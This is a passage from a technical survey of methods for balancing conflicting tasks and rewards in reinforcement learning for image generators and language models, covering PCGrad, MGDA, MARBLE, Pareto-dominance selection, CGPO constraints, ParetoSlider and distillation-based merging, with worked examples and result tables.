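Reinforcement learning has worked better on image tasks with compatible standards, as when Tian and colleagues trained a model on generation and editing together. *Skywork UniPic 2.0* (2025) describes training first on editing and then on generation, and reports that the tasks helped each other.

The closest evidence for fills and removals is still OneReward, where any interference was too weak to cancel the benefits of joint training. But training a separate copy of the generator for each task might have produced even larger improvements. Testing this would require training a fill model, a removal model and a joint model with the same judge and the same number of steps per task.

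## Can opposing updates be balanced as training runs?

When two tasks or rewards would change the same parameters in opposing ways, a developer can choose a new compromise at every training step instead of fixing the weight of each task or reward in advance. Two older methods, PCGrad and MGDA, do this for networks that learn several tasks at once. *MARBLE*, from May 2026, adapts MGDA to an image generator trained with five rewards.

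### Two compromises between the same gradients

Take the earlier gradients again, (4, 1) for task A and (−1, 1) for task B, whose sum makes B slightly worse.

PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), a gradient surgery method from Yu and colleagues, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. A's gradient becomes (2.5, 2.5), which neither helps nor harms B, and B's becomes (−0.29, 1.18). The update is their sum, (2.21, 3.68).

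MGDA, the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm, considers every weighted average of the gradients, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. These averages form the convex hull of the gradients, which for two gradients is the straight line between their tips. MGDA moves along the shortest vector in this set:

$$d=\sum_k \alpha_k^*\,g_k,\qquad \alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha_k\ge 0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k=1}\Big\|\sum_k\alpha_k\,g_k\Big\|^2$$

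The line from (4, 1) to (−1, 1) comes closest to the origin at (0, 1), where A has a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8.

| Method | Relative weights of A and B | Update | Gain for A per unit of movement | Gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.50, 0.50 | (3, 2) | 3.88 | −0.28 |
| PCGrad | 0.32, 0.68 | (2.21, 3.68) | 2.92 | 0.34 |
| MGDA | 0.20, 0.80 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This table lists weights for PCGrad because its update is also a weighted sum of the original gradients, as Kurin, De Palma and colleagues showed in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022). Fixed weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would have given the same update direction as MGDA at this step. The methods differ from fixed weights only in that their weights are recalculated at each step.

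MGDA's direction $d$ improves every task whenever it isn't zero. If moving along $d$ improved some task at a rate below $\|d\|^2$, shifting a little weight to that task's gradient would make $d$ shorter, but $d$ is already the shortest weighted average of the task gradients. If $d$ is zero, no small step can improve all the tasks at once. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) calls this state by its usual name, Pareto stationarity.

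PCGrad also avoids harming either task when there are only two. With three or more, removing a conflict with one task can bring back a conflict with another, so the result depends on the order in which PCGrad handles the tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that its need for a random order suggests that removing the "conflicting" part isn't always right.

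Neither method is guaranteed to stop at a good point. For two tasks with convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad either minimizes the total loss or reaches a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. MGDA stops at such points too. Suppose A's gradient is (4, 0) and B's is (−1, 0). A small step to the right helps A four times as much as it harms B. Adding the gradients produces this step, but PCGrad and MGDA both return zero.

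The guarantees also assume exact gradients and very small steps. In practice, developers estimate gradients from a batch of outputs and pass them to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter separately and can turn an update direction that harms no task into one that does.

Fills and removals can produce exactly opposed gradients if the network responds to both tasks the same way. MGDA and PCGrad would then leave the generator unchanged, so they can't replace a prompt that lets the network respond to the two tasks differently.

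### How MARBLE chooses its weights

*MARBLE* starts from the observation that many pictures are informative for only some rewards. A generator can't learn to draw legible text from a picture of a cat, for example, and a picture with perfect lettering may be average in beauty. *MARBLE* calls such pictures specialist samples. If a picture is two standard deviations above its group on text rendering and average on four other rewards, its combined advantage with equal weights is only 0.4.

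The full method has four steps:

1. Compute a separate advantage for each reward by comparing pictures made from the same prompt.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_k$ for each reward from the same batch of pictures, and divide it by its length to get $\hat g_k$.
3. Find the weights $\alpha^*$ that make $\sum_k\alpha_k\hat g_k$ as short as possible. This is MGDA's problem, a quadratic programme, applied to gradients of equal length.
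4. Multiply the result by the average length of the original gradients, and add the penalty for drifting from the reference model separately.

The second step matters because MGDA gives more weight to shorter gradients, as when it gave B a weight of 0.8. Without this step, differences in scale largely determined the weights and training failed.

Five rewards need five backward passes through the network, plus one for the drift penalty. To save time, the team solves for the weights only every tenth step and reuses them in between. It also smooths them:

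$$\bar\alpha_t = 0.7\,\bar\alpha_{t-1} + 0.3\,\alpha_t^*$$

If no picture in a batch gets the text right, the solver may set the weight for text rendering to zero, and that reward would then have no influence for ten steps without smoothing. Smoothing lowers a previous weight of 0.20 only to 0.14.

Reusing the weights saves time because of the training method, DiffusionNFT. It adds noise to the model's own pictures and trains the network on them with a loss that has two parts. Lowering $\mathcal L^+$ moves the model towards a picture, and lowering $\mathcal L^-$ moves it away. The advantage $A$ only sets the mixture:

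$$\ell = r\,\mathcal L^+ + (1-r)\,\mathcal L^-,\qquad r=\frac12+\frac{A}{2A_{\max}}$$

Now take the weighted average of five such losses, one per reward. Because the weights add up to one, the result has the same form, with $r$ replaced by

$$\sum_k\alpha_k r_k=\frac12+\frac{\sum_k\alpha_k A_k}{2A_{\max}}$$

The weighted average of the five gradients therefore exactly equals the gradient for a single advantage, $\bar A=\sum_k\alpha_kA_k$, provided that no advantage exceeds $A_{\max}$. The team set $A_{\max}$ to 5 and never saw an advantage exceed it. Between refreshes, one backward pass is enough for all the rewards.

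### What the five-reward experiment found

The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, text rendering, HPS, CLIPScore (a measure of match to the prompt) and PickScore (another predictor of human preference). It compared MARBLE with two other ways of training on several rewards. One summed the scores. The other trained on different rewards in stages, using a hand-designed schedule that returned to earlier rewards so the model wouldn't forget them.

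| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| Weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| Stages scheduled by hand | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.293 | 0.331 |
| MARBLE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 |

The first row shows the original model with guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt. Compared with that row, MARBLE improved all five rewards, though CLIPScore barely changed, while the weighted sum lowered both PickScore and CLIPScore. The hand-made schedule did better than MARBLE on those two.

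People nevertheless preferred MARBLE's pictures. Twenty participants rated 30 pictures from each method on a scale of 1 to 5, and image quality averaged 4.41 for MARBLE, 3.58 for the hand-made schedule and 2.79 for the weighted sum. Their ratings correlated much better with HPS (0.66) than with PickScore (0.17), so the lower PickScore may not matter much. The study was small, and the paper doesn't claim the differences are statistically significant.

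Training ran at 0.97 times the speed of the weighted sum and used 14% more memory. Solving for the weights at every step cut the speed to 0.56 times that of the weighted sum.

The team also measured how well each update agreed with the five separate gradients. The weighted sum opposed at least one reward in four of the five batches measured (80%), and MARBLE opposed none. This last result follows from the mathematics of the shortest vector, so it isn't really an experimental finding.

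The guarantee also covers only the steps at which MARBLE solves for new weights. The solver uses gradients scaled to equal length, but on the nine steps in between, MARBLE applies the weights to gradients at their natural lengths, so the guarantee no longer holds. With two rewards, the shortest weighted average of equally long gradients always has equal weights. In the earlier example, the steps in between would then follow (1.5, 1), which harms B just as the plain sum does.

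### Moving weights are still weights

*MARBLE* attributes the weighted sum's failure to adding rewards together, "not merely a poor choice of scalar weights". This is hard to accept because, by its own proof, MARBLE also reduces each picture to one number, $\bar A$, between refreshes. It normalises each reward before adding, as GDPO does, and changes the weights over time. But the picture with excellent text still has its text reward averaged with four rewards for which it is ordinary. Giving text rendering a weight of 0.3 raises the picture's combined advantage from 0.4 to 0.6.

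We can separate the two changes with the team's test of fixed equal weights, which kept the normalised advantages but set every weight to 0.2:

| Training | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of scores | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.300 | 6.15 |
| Normalised, fixed equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.346 | 6.55 |
| MARBLE | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22.62 | 0.355 | 6.59 |
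| MARBLE, new weights every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.301 | 5.89 |

This run of MARBLE scored slightly differently from the one in the main comparison, so very small gaps mean little. Fixed equal weights achieved all of MARBLE's improvement over the weighted sum on PickScore and more than four fifths of it on HPS and aesthetics, but they did not achieve the high scores on GenEval and text rendering. The solver therefore helps mainly with these two specialist rewards.

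The update with fixed equal weights is the same one the team called the weighted sum when measuring conflicts, because both average the five separate gradients equally. This update opposed at least one reward in four out of five batches but still produced good preference scores, which supports the view of Yu and colleagues that conflict between gradients isn't harmful in itself.

In the last row, solving for new weights at every step did worse than fixed equal weights on all three preference measures, even though it follows MGDA most closely. The team attributes this to noise in weights estimated from a single batch. The results also depended on how strongly the team smoothed the weights. With a smoothing factor of 0.1 instead of 0.7, text rendering fell to 0.80, below the result with fixed weights. So developers using MARBLE don't have to choose five weights, but they do have to choose a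 refresh interval and a smoothing factor.

During training, the weight for GenEval often rose to about 0.3, while the weight for HPS mostly stayed below 0.2. The team thinks the weights partly reflect how hard each reward is to improve. But the formula contains no measure of difficulty, and overlap between rewards could produce the same pattern. If two of three rewards have identical gradients, those two split half the weight and the third gets the other half. HPS, PickScore and CLIPScore probably overlap in this way, which would leave more weight for GenEval and text rendering.

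### The case for tuned fixed weights

If these methods only choose weights, well-chosen fixed weights might work just as well. Two groups tested this in 2022, mainly on supervised learning, where networks learn from examples with known answers.

Kurin and colleagues compared the unweighted sum with PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods on three sets of image tasks, including recognising 40 attributes of faces. They gave every method the standard safeguards against overfitting, which happens when a network learns its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. No method consistently beat the unweighted sum. On the face data, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the unweighted sum per pass through the data. The researchers suggest that the other methods had looked better in earlier work because they also limit overfitting, which developers can do with less computation.

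Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the fixed weights as well. They trained models to translate from English into French and a second language at once, and varied French's share of the training data from 10% to 90%. The results formed a Pareto front, with each share giving a different compromise between the two languages. PCGrad, MGDA and the other methods matched that front or fell short of it. In most runs, the weights these methods set barely changed during training.

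With French and Romanian, fixed weights did clearly better than the special methods. Romanian had far fewer examples, and fixed weights of about 30% and 70% gave the best test results for both languages, while the special methods stayed near equal weights. Computing separate gradients also slowed the special methods from about 12 training steps per second to 5. A network with four times as many layers, trained with fixed weights, ran at about the same speed and improved results for both languages.

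Xin and colleagues think many published gains came from poorly tuned baselines. They found that testing only a few learning rates could shift the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. But each of their fronts took 54 training runs, and they call this kind of search computationally prohibitive.

OneReward gives each task a fixed share of training rounds, which is a fixed weight in the same sense. A search like Xin's would mean training the generator with several other mixes before concluding that the gradients from fills and removals need special treatment.

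### Has anyone repeated the test in reinforcement learning?

Xin and colleagues left reinforcement learning as an open question. Kurin and colleagues tested it on simulated robot arms learning 10 or 50 tasks. Yu and colleagues had reported a large advantage for PCGrad in this kind of training, but once Kurin's team stabilised the plain sum with standard techniques, such as normalising the rewards, no special method did significantly better than the plain sum. With 50 tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

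*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results with a different training algorithm. On 50 robot-arm tasks, the plain sum succeeded 63.3% of the time, PCGrad 59.7%, and FAMO, which adjusts the weights without computing separate gradients, 74.5%. The paper traces the conflicts to the critic, a second network that predicts future rewards, and reports no similar conflicts in the policy. GRPO, which has no critic, also reached 74.5% without any balancing. Image generators usually train without a critic too, so FAMO's gain may not carry over to them.

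The broadest test on language models comes from Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly, using nine ways of combining the three rewards. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy ended 0.14 below its peak under equal fixed weights and 0.42 below under MGDA. The pattern reversed on Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy under equal weights ended 0.20 below its peak, and equal weighting was the only method under which one objective clearly declined as others improved.

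Lu and Jiang also explain how a reward can fall without comparing any gradients. If $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ is a small step size, the expected change in reward $r_m$ is approximately

$$\Delta r_m\approx\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)$$

averaged over prompts. A reward improves if the outputs with high combined scores also tend to score well on that reward. Their method, COVER, raises a reward's weight when a similar covariance falls below a target. In one set of runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, with accuracy's share of the total weight reaching 74%. The obvious comparison is with a weight fixed near 74% from the start. The covariance was also an imperfect warning, because accuracy in mathematics fell from its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts.

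Some evidence favours changing the reward weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) compared whole Pareto fronts for language models. With two training algorithms, including GRPO, it found that weights updated from gradients gave better average results than fixed weights. With a third algorithm, the updated weights improved brevity and clarity but not accuracy. These averages cover every point on a front, so they don't show whether the best single fixed setting would have matched the updated weights.

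For image generators, the closest attempt is a test in *MARBLE* that doubled the weights of GenEval and text rendering. The model scored 0.90 on GenEval and 0.92 on text rendering, but its PickScore fell to 21.06. However, *MARBLE* appears to have applied these weights to the sum of raw scores, which already did well on the specialist rewards and badly on preference. A fairer comparison would use normalised advantages with unequal fixed weights, such as 0.3 for GenEval. Trying just three values for each of the four free weights would take 81 training runs, so MARBLE could still be worth using even if its single run only matched the best of them.

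## Can conflicting preferences be used without fixing weights?

MGDA and *MARBLE* recalculate the weights during training, but every update still uses weights. A developer can avoid choosing weights in advance by training only on comparisons where all the rewards rank the outputs the same way, by turning some criteria into requirements, or by letting the user set the weights after training.

### Learning from clear wins

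One output *Pareto-dominates* another if it is no worse on any reward and better on at least one:

$$x^a \succ_P x^b \iff r_k(x^a)\ge r_k(x^b)\ \text{for every } k\ \text{ and }\ r_k(x^a)>r_k(x^b)\ \text{for some } k$$

The dominating output has the higher total under any set of positive weights, so nobody has to choose the weights to know which output is better. Suppose a generator makes four pictures of a violinist:

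| Picture | Aesthetics | Structure | Compared with the group averages (0.575 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | above, below |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | below, above |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | above, below |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | below, below |

Picture 1 dominates pictures 3 and 4, and picture 2 dominates picture 4. The other three pairs are trade-offs. No picture dominates 1 or 2, so these two form the group's Pareto front.

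Jang and colleagues used much the same idea when they trained with DPO only on pairs free of conflict, which worked better than training on random pairs. *Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already applied the idea to reinforcement learning for an image generator, using four rewards: aesthetics, human preference, match to the text and positive emotion. The generator made a batch of images for each prompt and was trained only on those that no other image in the batch dominated. In the example, these would be pictures 1 and 2.

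Each training prompt also began with an identifier for one of the four rewards, and the update was meant to raise that reward. After training, the prompt normally contains all four identifiers, but a user can include just one to favour its reward. Lee and colleagues report that Parrot did better than several earlier methods on all four criteria. They also trained a second network that adds detail to prompts, so selecting images may not explain the whole improvement.

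This selection always passes the image with the highest score on any one reward, barring ties. In the example, an image that scored 1.0 for aesthetics and 0 for structure would join the front. Parrot can therefore reinforce an image that exploits one reward and fails on all the others. *POCA* (2026) uses a similar selection for images that contain text, aiming to remove ambiguous training signals.

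### Recovering comparisons from discarded outputs

Another way to deal with conflict is to discard the outputs that show it. GD²PO, an extension of GDPO, drops any output that is above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. In the example, it drops pictures 1, 2 and 3 and trains only on picture 4, the worst of the group.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *GPDPO* that this filter throws away a lot of useful information. They trained language models to call software tools, and between 23% and 27% of the answers the filter discarded made exactly the right calls. The filter's decisions also depended on which other answers were in the group. Adding 60 answers to a group of four changed the decision for 16% of the original answers when there were two rewards, and for 27% when there were three.

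GPDPO keeps the filter but adds a second loss for every dominance pair that includes a discarded output. If $x^w$ dominates $x^l$, the loss is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x^w)-u(x^l)]\big)$$

where $u(x)$ is the average change in the log-probability of the output's tokens since the model generated it. This is close to the DPO loss, with the latest sampling policy as the reference model. The added loss only adjusts the probabilities of discarded outputs and treats the others as fixed points of comparison. In the example, it makes pictures 1 and 2 more likely relative to picture 4, and picture 1 more likely relative to picture 3. It needs no new samples or scores.

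The team tested the method on API-Bank, a set of 597 questions that require tool calls. One reward was for correct calls and another for longer written reasoning, up to 512 words. A third, used in half the experiments, was for correct format. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Method | 1.7B model, two rewards | 1.7B, three | 4B model, two rewards | 4B, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
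| GRPO | 60.47 | 59.80 | 64.82 | 64.15 |
| GDPO | 60.97 | 61.14 | 65.49 | 62.31 |
| GD²PO | 62.48 | 62.48 | 64.66 | 63.32 |
| GPDPO | 64.99 | 63.32 | 66.00 | 65.33 |

GPDPO was the most accurate in every column, but its lead over the next best method was only 0.5 to 2.5 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and with 597 questions the standard error is about 2 points, so the evidence for an improvement is modest.

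One variant ordered the pairs by their summed rewards instead of by dominance. With the smaller model and two rewards, its accuracy was 61.81%, below the 62.48% of GD²PO, which uses no pairs. This suggests that the gain came from ordering pairs by dominance and not just from adding pairs, though the difference is again small.

### Clear wins become rare

If $M$ rewards are unrelated and never tie, the chance that one of two random outputs dominates the other is

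$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^M=2^{\,1-M}$$

If the rewards are independent, the chance that one of two random outputs beats the other on every reward is 50% with two rewards, 12.5% with four and 0.2% with ten. Conflict between rewards lowers the chance further. For two normally distributed rewards with a correlation of −0.5, it falls from 50% to about 33%.

Parrot's selection has a corresponding problem. With many rewards, most images are on the Pareto front, so selecting the front excludes few of them. In a group of eight images with unrelated rewards, an average of 2.7 are on the front with two rewards, 4.5 with three and 5.8 with four.

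By contrast, clear comparisons seem common in the figures from Xu and colleagues. With two rewards, 88.42% of discarded answers had a clear comparison with at least one of the other three answers in their group, and with three rewards, 86.67% did. But answers often tied on these rewards. Of the 52,421 dominance pairs in one two-reward run, 88% were tied on one reward, and the winner was better on both in only 12%. The third reward, for format, was either 0 or 1, so answers often tied on it too, and it ruled out few pairs. Most image scores are continuous and rarely tie exactly, so image generators would probably have fewer clear comparisons.

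The decline does appear in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. Its method generates 50 images per prompt before training, finds their Pareto front, and trains the generator to move the scores of new images towards it. After training, 47.98% of images beat the original model's on two rewards, but only 17.10% beat them on all four. This drop exaggerates the effect of adding criteria, because the method had stopped training on the other two rewards, which it classified as too easy to exploit. A generator trained on an equally weighted sum of all four showed a smaller drop, from 26.59% to 12.68%.

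Dominance also ignores how large a difference is. A picture that is far more beautiful than another but scores 0.001 lower on structure doesn't dominate it, even if the 0.001 is only noise. Developers could treat such small differences as ties, but they would then have to choose a margin for each reward.

### Turning a criterion into a requirement

Some criteria work better as requirements than as goals. Better light can't make up for a removal that leaves half the lamp behind. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, developed a method of this kind for language models at Meta. It is called Constrained Generative Policy Optimization, or CGPO, and for a single task it aims to solve

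$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,c)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(x\text{ meets every requirement})=1,\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le \mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

The model writes one or more answers to each prompt. A judge, which can be a simple program or a language model, checks each answer against the requirements. An answer fails if it misses any requirement. In the main version, training makes answers more likely if they passed and have a high reward, and less likely if they failed and have a low reward.

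The Meta team sorted the prompts by task and gave each task its own reward model, judges and training settings. Mathematics answers had to be correct, because the reward model sometimes gave high scores to wrong ones. Answers to harmless chat requests had to address the request, because the reward model sometimes gave high scores to refusals. The team objected to using one set of weights for all prompts because a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness, for example, may work well for ordinary requests but produce risky answers to dangerous ones.

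CGPO was tested by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five tasks, including chat, mathematics and coding, and safety. Compared with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, CGPO improved results by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, by 7.4% on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 and by 5% on the coding test HumanEval. The gains in mathematics, instruction following and knowledge were about 2%. PPO's coding results fell sharply partway through training, while CGPO's kept improving.

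A single model may not achieve all of these gains, since one version of CGPO did best on the chat tests and another did best on mathematics and coding. Some of the improvement may also come from the judges' extra information. A program that checks a mathematical answer can detect errors that a model trained on human preferences misses, and a developer could also use that information in an ordinary reward.

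Little later work seems to build directly on CGPO. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), about models that correct their own reasoning, is one paper that does. Much of the other research on requirements uses Lagrange multipliers, which CGPO was designed to avoid.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe the general form. Some rewards keep fixed weights $w_k$, and each of the others must reach a minimum average $b_j$. Training then maximises

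$$\sum_k w_k\,r_k+\sum_j \lambda_j\,(r_j-b_j)$$

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The multiplier $\lambda_j$ rises while the average of $r_j$ is below $b_j$, and falls towards zero once the average is above it. It is in effect a weight that training adjusts until the model meets the requirement.

The adjustment can be unstable because the policy and the multipliers keep changing in response to each other. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which both spiral away from the solution. Averaging over all the steps can still give the right answer, but developers normally release the last version of a model. Li and colleagues therefore make each update account for a prediction of the next one. They prove that the last version then converges to the solution if the policy can take any form, and gets close to it for a neural network under further assumptions.

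### When a limit suits better than a weight

A limit makes sense when outputs below it are useless and exceeding it adds little, as when an edit must remove a lamp completely or a sign must be spelled correctly. The developer has to know where to set the limit, but doesn't have to decide how much beauty to trade for better spelling. A weight is better when every improvement counts and neither criterion has an obvious minimum, as with lighting and composition.

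The best choice of outputs also depends on whether a limit applies to every output or only to the average. Take the three pictures that scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on aesthetics and structure. No weighted sum selects the third. But if every picture must score at least 0.4 on structure, the first is ruled out and the third is the most beautiful one left. If only the average must reach 0.4, the generator can make the first picture 60% of the time and the second 40%. This raises average aesthetics from 0.45 to 0.6, but most users get pictures with ruined hands. CGPO's requirement applies to every output, while the limits in the Lagrangian version apply to averages.

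A limit could also have helped with the editor that learned to return the photograph unchanged. If preserving the background were a requirement and the model were rewarded only for carrying out the edit, an unchanged photograph would meet the requirement but receive no reward.

Setting a limit requires a score that means the same thing for every request. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model aren't comparable across requests in this way, so yes-or-no checks are safer. The generator must also meet the limit often enough to have passing examples to learn from.

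### Letting the user choose

Developers can also leave the trade-off open until someone uses the model. ParetoSlider, the method of Golan and colleagues, trains one diffusion model that takes the weights as an input. For each prompt, training draws a random set of weights $\omega$ that add up to one, making sure to include extreme settings. The generator receives the weights with the prompt and makes a group of images, and the method computes a separate advantage and loss for each reward. It then minimises

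$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_m \omega_m\,\mathcal{L}_m$$

plus a penalty for drift. Over many prompts, the generator learns how its images should change with the weights. The user can then move a slider without any retraining. With two rewards, the weight input made training only about 4% slower.

The separate losses probably matter less than they seem to. By the same argument as for *MARBLE*, they are equivalent to one loss for the weighted sum of the normalised advantages unless an advantage exceeds the cap of 5. The team made 24 images per prompt, which limits advantages to about 4.8, so the cap never applies. The benefit over adding raw scores must therefore come from normalising the rewards.

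How the weights enter the network also matters. Adding them as extra tokens next to the text prompt gave weak control, and the images drifted towards the dominant reward. Feeding the weights into every block of the network worked better. The input method may also matter for task labels, which developers often put only in the prompt.

For the experiment with photorealism and sketch rewards, the table shows scores from two evaluators that the team had not used in training, with photorealism first and sketch second:

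| Weight on sketch | ParetoSlider | Separate model for each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.62, 0.14 | 0.12, 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0.16 | 0.10, 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.07, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16, 0.20 | 0.07, 0.19 |

The separate models had switched almost completely to sketches at a weight of 0.25. But the team trained them on sums of raw scores, so using normalised rewards would have made the comparison fairer.

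The slider's effect was uneven. In a finer test with 21 settings, more than half of the total fall in photorealism happened between weights of 0.45 and 0.60. Even at the sketch end, the images stayed more photographic than the specialist model's.

In image editing, the slider controlled a trade-off between following the instruction and preserving the original. When the instruction was to turn a woman into a warrior, her freckles remained at the preservation end of the slider and disappeared at the instruction end. Hypervolume measures the whole range of results as the area of score combinations that at least one result matches or beats. ParetoSlider scored 0.169 and five separately trained models scored 0.167, with standard errors of about 0.023. Its practical advantage is therefore that it needs one model instead of five, since its edits were not measurably better. Changing the editor's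 existing text-guidance setting, which needs no training, scored 0.162, although the sample pictures had more visual flaws.

The researchers also trained a video generator to move between photorealism and animation, but the evidence for that is a set of sample frames.

How well the slider works depends on its rewards. Golan and colleagues warn that a sketch reward might respond to any grey picture, so the slider would just move images from colour to grey. Because the method adds its losses with linear weights, it also can't generally reach compromises on non-convex parts of the Pareto front. Users who don't move the slider get a fixed set of default weights, which the developer still has to choose.

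### Fill and removal have no useful middle

These methods can help with conflicts within a task. In the earlier example, one picture of a violinist has beautiful light and six fingers, and the other has flat light and correct hands. Neither picture dominates the other, but a model can still learn from a third with beautiful light and correct hands, which dominates both. Requiring correct hands selects the second picture. A slider lets the user decide how much structure matters compared with light, although few people would choose better light over correct hands.

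The methods don't directly address gradient conflict. CGPO's tasks still update the same parameters, and so do ParetoSlider's different settings.

When tasks conflict, the generator and its rewards both need to be conditioned on the task. Suppose a developer scores every picture on two rewards, one for filling a region and one for removing an object. The picture with a new vase scores (0.9, 0.1), and the one with a bare wall scores (0.2, 0.9). A method that learns only from pairs where one picture is better on both rewards ignores this pair, even though the vase is clearly better for a fill request and the bare wall for a removal request. If the developer instead requires both a new vase and no new object, no picture is acceptable. CGPO avoids this problem because it chooses the judges separately for each task.

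A slider between the two tasks would be no more useful. At the halfway point, the reward is 0.50 for the vase and 0.55 for the wall, so both users would get a wall. A generator that learned to blend the two might draw a faint vase, which is wrong for both users. Users get what they asked for only at the ends of the slider, where the weights simply identify the task.

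## Is it better to train the tasks apart and merge them afterwards?

If two tasks need no compromise, a developer can train a separate generator for each and then train one model to copy both. Xu and colleagues did this for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, training one generator for text-to-image and one for editing. They merged the two by on-policy distillation, with the two generators as teachers and the merged model as the student.

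### How the student learns

The student starts as a copy of the original model. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of requests from one task and load the teacher for that task.
2. Have the student turn noise into pictures, and save every intermediate state.
3. At each saved state, compute the direction (velocity) that the student predicts and the one that the teacher predicts.
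4. Adjust the student to reduce the squared difference between them.

If $k(c)$ is the task that condition $c$ belongs to, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}=\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|v_\theta(x_{t_n},t_n,c)-v_{k(c)}(x_{t_n},t_n,c)\big\|^2\right]$$

The second step makes the method "on-policy". A student trained only on the teacher's intermediate states would get no practice at recovering from its own errors.

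This loss contains no rewards. The text-to-image rewards were used to train one teacher and the editing rewards the other, so the two sets never conflict over the same picture. But both tasks still update the same parameters, so their gradients can still conflict. Each teacher was also trained on a weighted sum of its own task's rewards. If the text-to-image teacher learned to favour beautiful light over correct fingers, the student copies that preference.

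In theory, merging and mixed reinforcement learning have the same goal. The reward minus the drift penalty is highest for the best policy, $\pi^*$. A perfectly trained teacher would be $\pi^*$, so a student that minimises its KL divergence from the teacher also maximises the penalised reward. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionOPD*, show what this divergence is for a sampler that adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each step:

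$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the average next states under the student and the teacher. The expression equals the squared velocity difference times a number that depends only on the step, so the Qwen loss differs only in how it weights the steps. Any advantage of merging must therefore come from real training falling short of the ideal.

One likely advantage is a richer training signal, because a teacher gives a complete direction at every step, while a reward gives one number for a finished picture. If a generator rarely draws a bare wall, GRPO has few good removals to reinforce, but a trained removal teacher could correct every attempt. Someone still has to train that teacher, but they can choose the data, settings and training time for removal alone.

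Xu and colleagues justify their loss with an upper bound on how far the student's pictures can be from the teacher's. The bound multiplies the velocity error by $e^{\int L_t\,dt}$, where $L_t$ limits how sharply the teacher's prediction can change with the picture. If that integral were 5, the factor would be about 148, so a small velocity error would not guarantee similar pictures.

### The Qwen comparison has no numbers

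The merged Qwen model gained 78 arena points over the original for text-to-image and 93 for editing. On the team's own text-to-image benchmark, its score rose from 55.23 to 57.84 out of 100, with the largest gain in creative generation (58.22 to 64.94).

These figures compare the whole procedure against using no reinforcement learning. To test merging itself, Xu and colleagues also trained one model on both tasks with all the rewards at once. They say this mixed model improved on the original in texture, composition and realism, but the merged model had sharper details, followed prompts better and preserved faces more faithfully.

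Their report concludes that "qualitative and quantitative evaluations" confirm this advantage, but it gives only example pictures for the mixed model, and no score. It also doesn't say how much training the mixed model had, or how the two teachers scored before merging. The pictures are weak evidence that merging is better, but they do show that mixed training did not fail.

### Merging teachers for single rewards

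Two studies from May 2026 do give numbers. Both used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained each teacher on one kind of reward. DiffusionOPD had three teachers, one each for GenEval, text rendering and aesthetics. The average in this table covers eight measures, each rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Training | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | HPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval teacher | 0.96 | 0.40 | 22.04 | 0.248 | 0.473 |
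| Text teacher | 0.65 | 0.93 | 22.27 | 0.272 | 0.550 |
| Aesthetic teacher | 0.49 | 0.59 | 24.02 | 0.346 | 0.698 |
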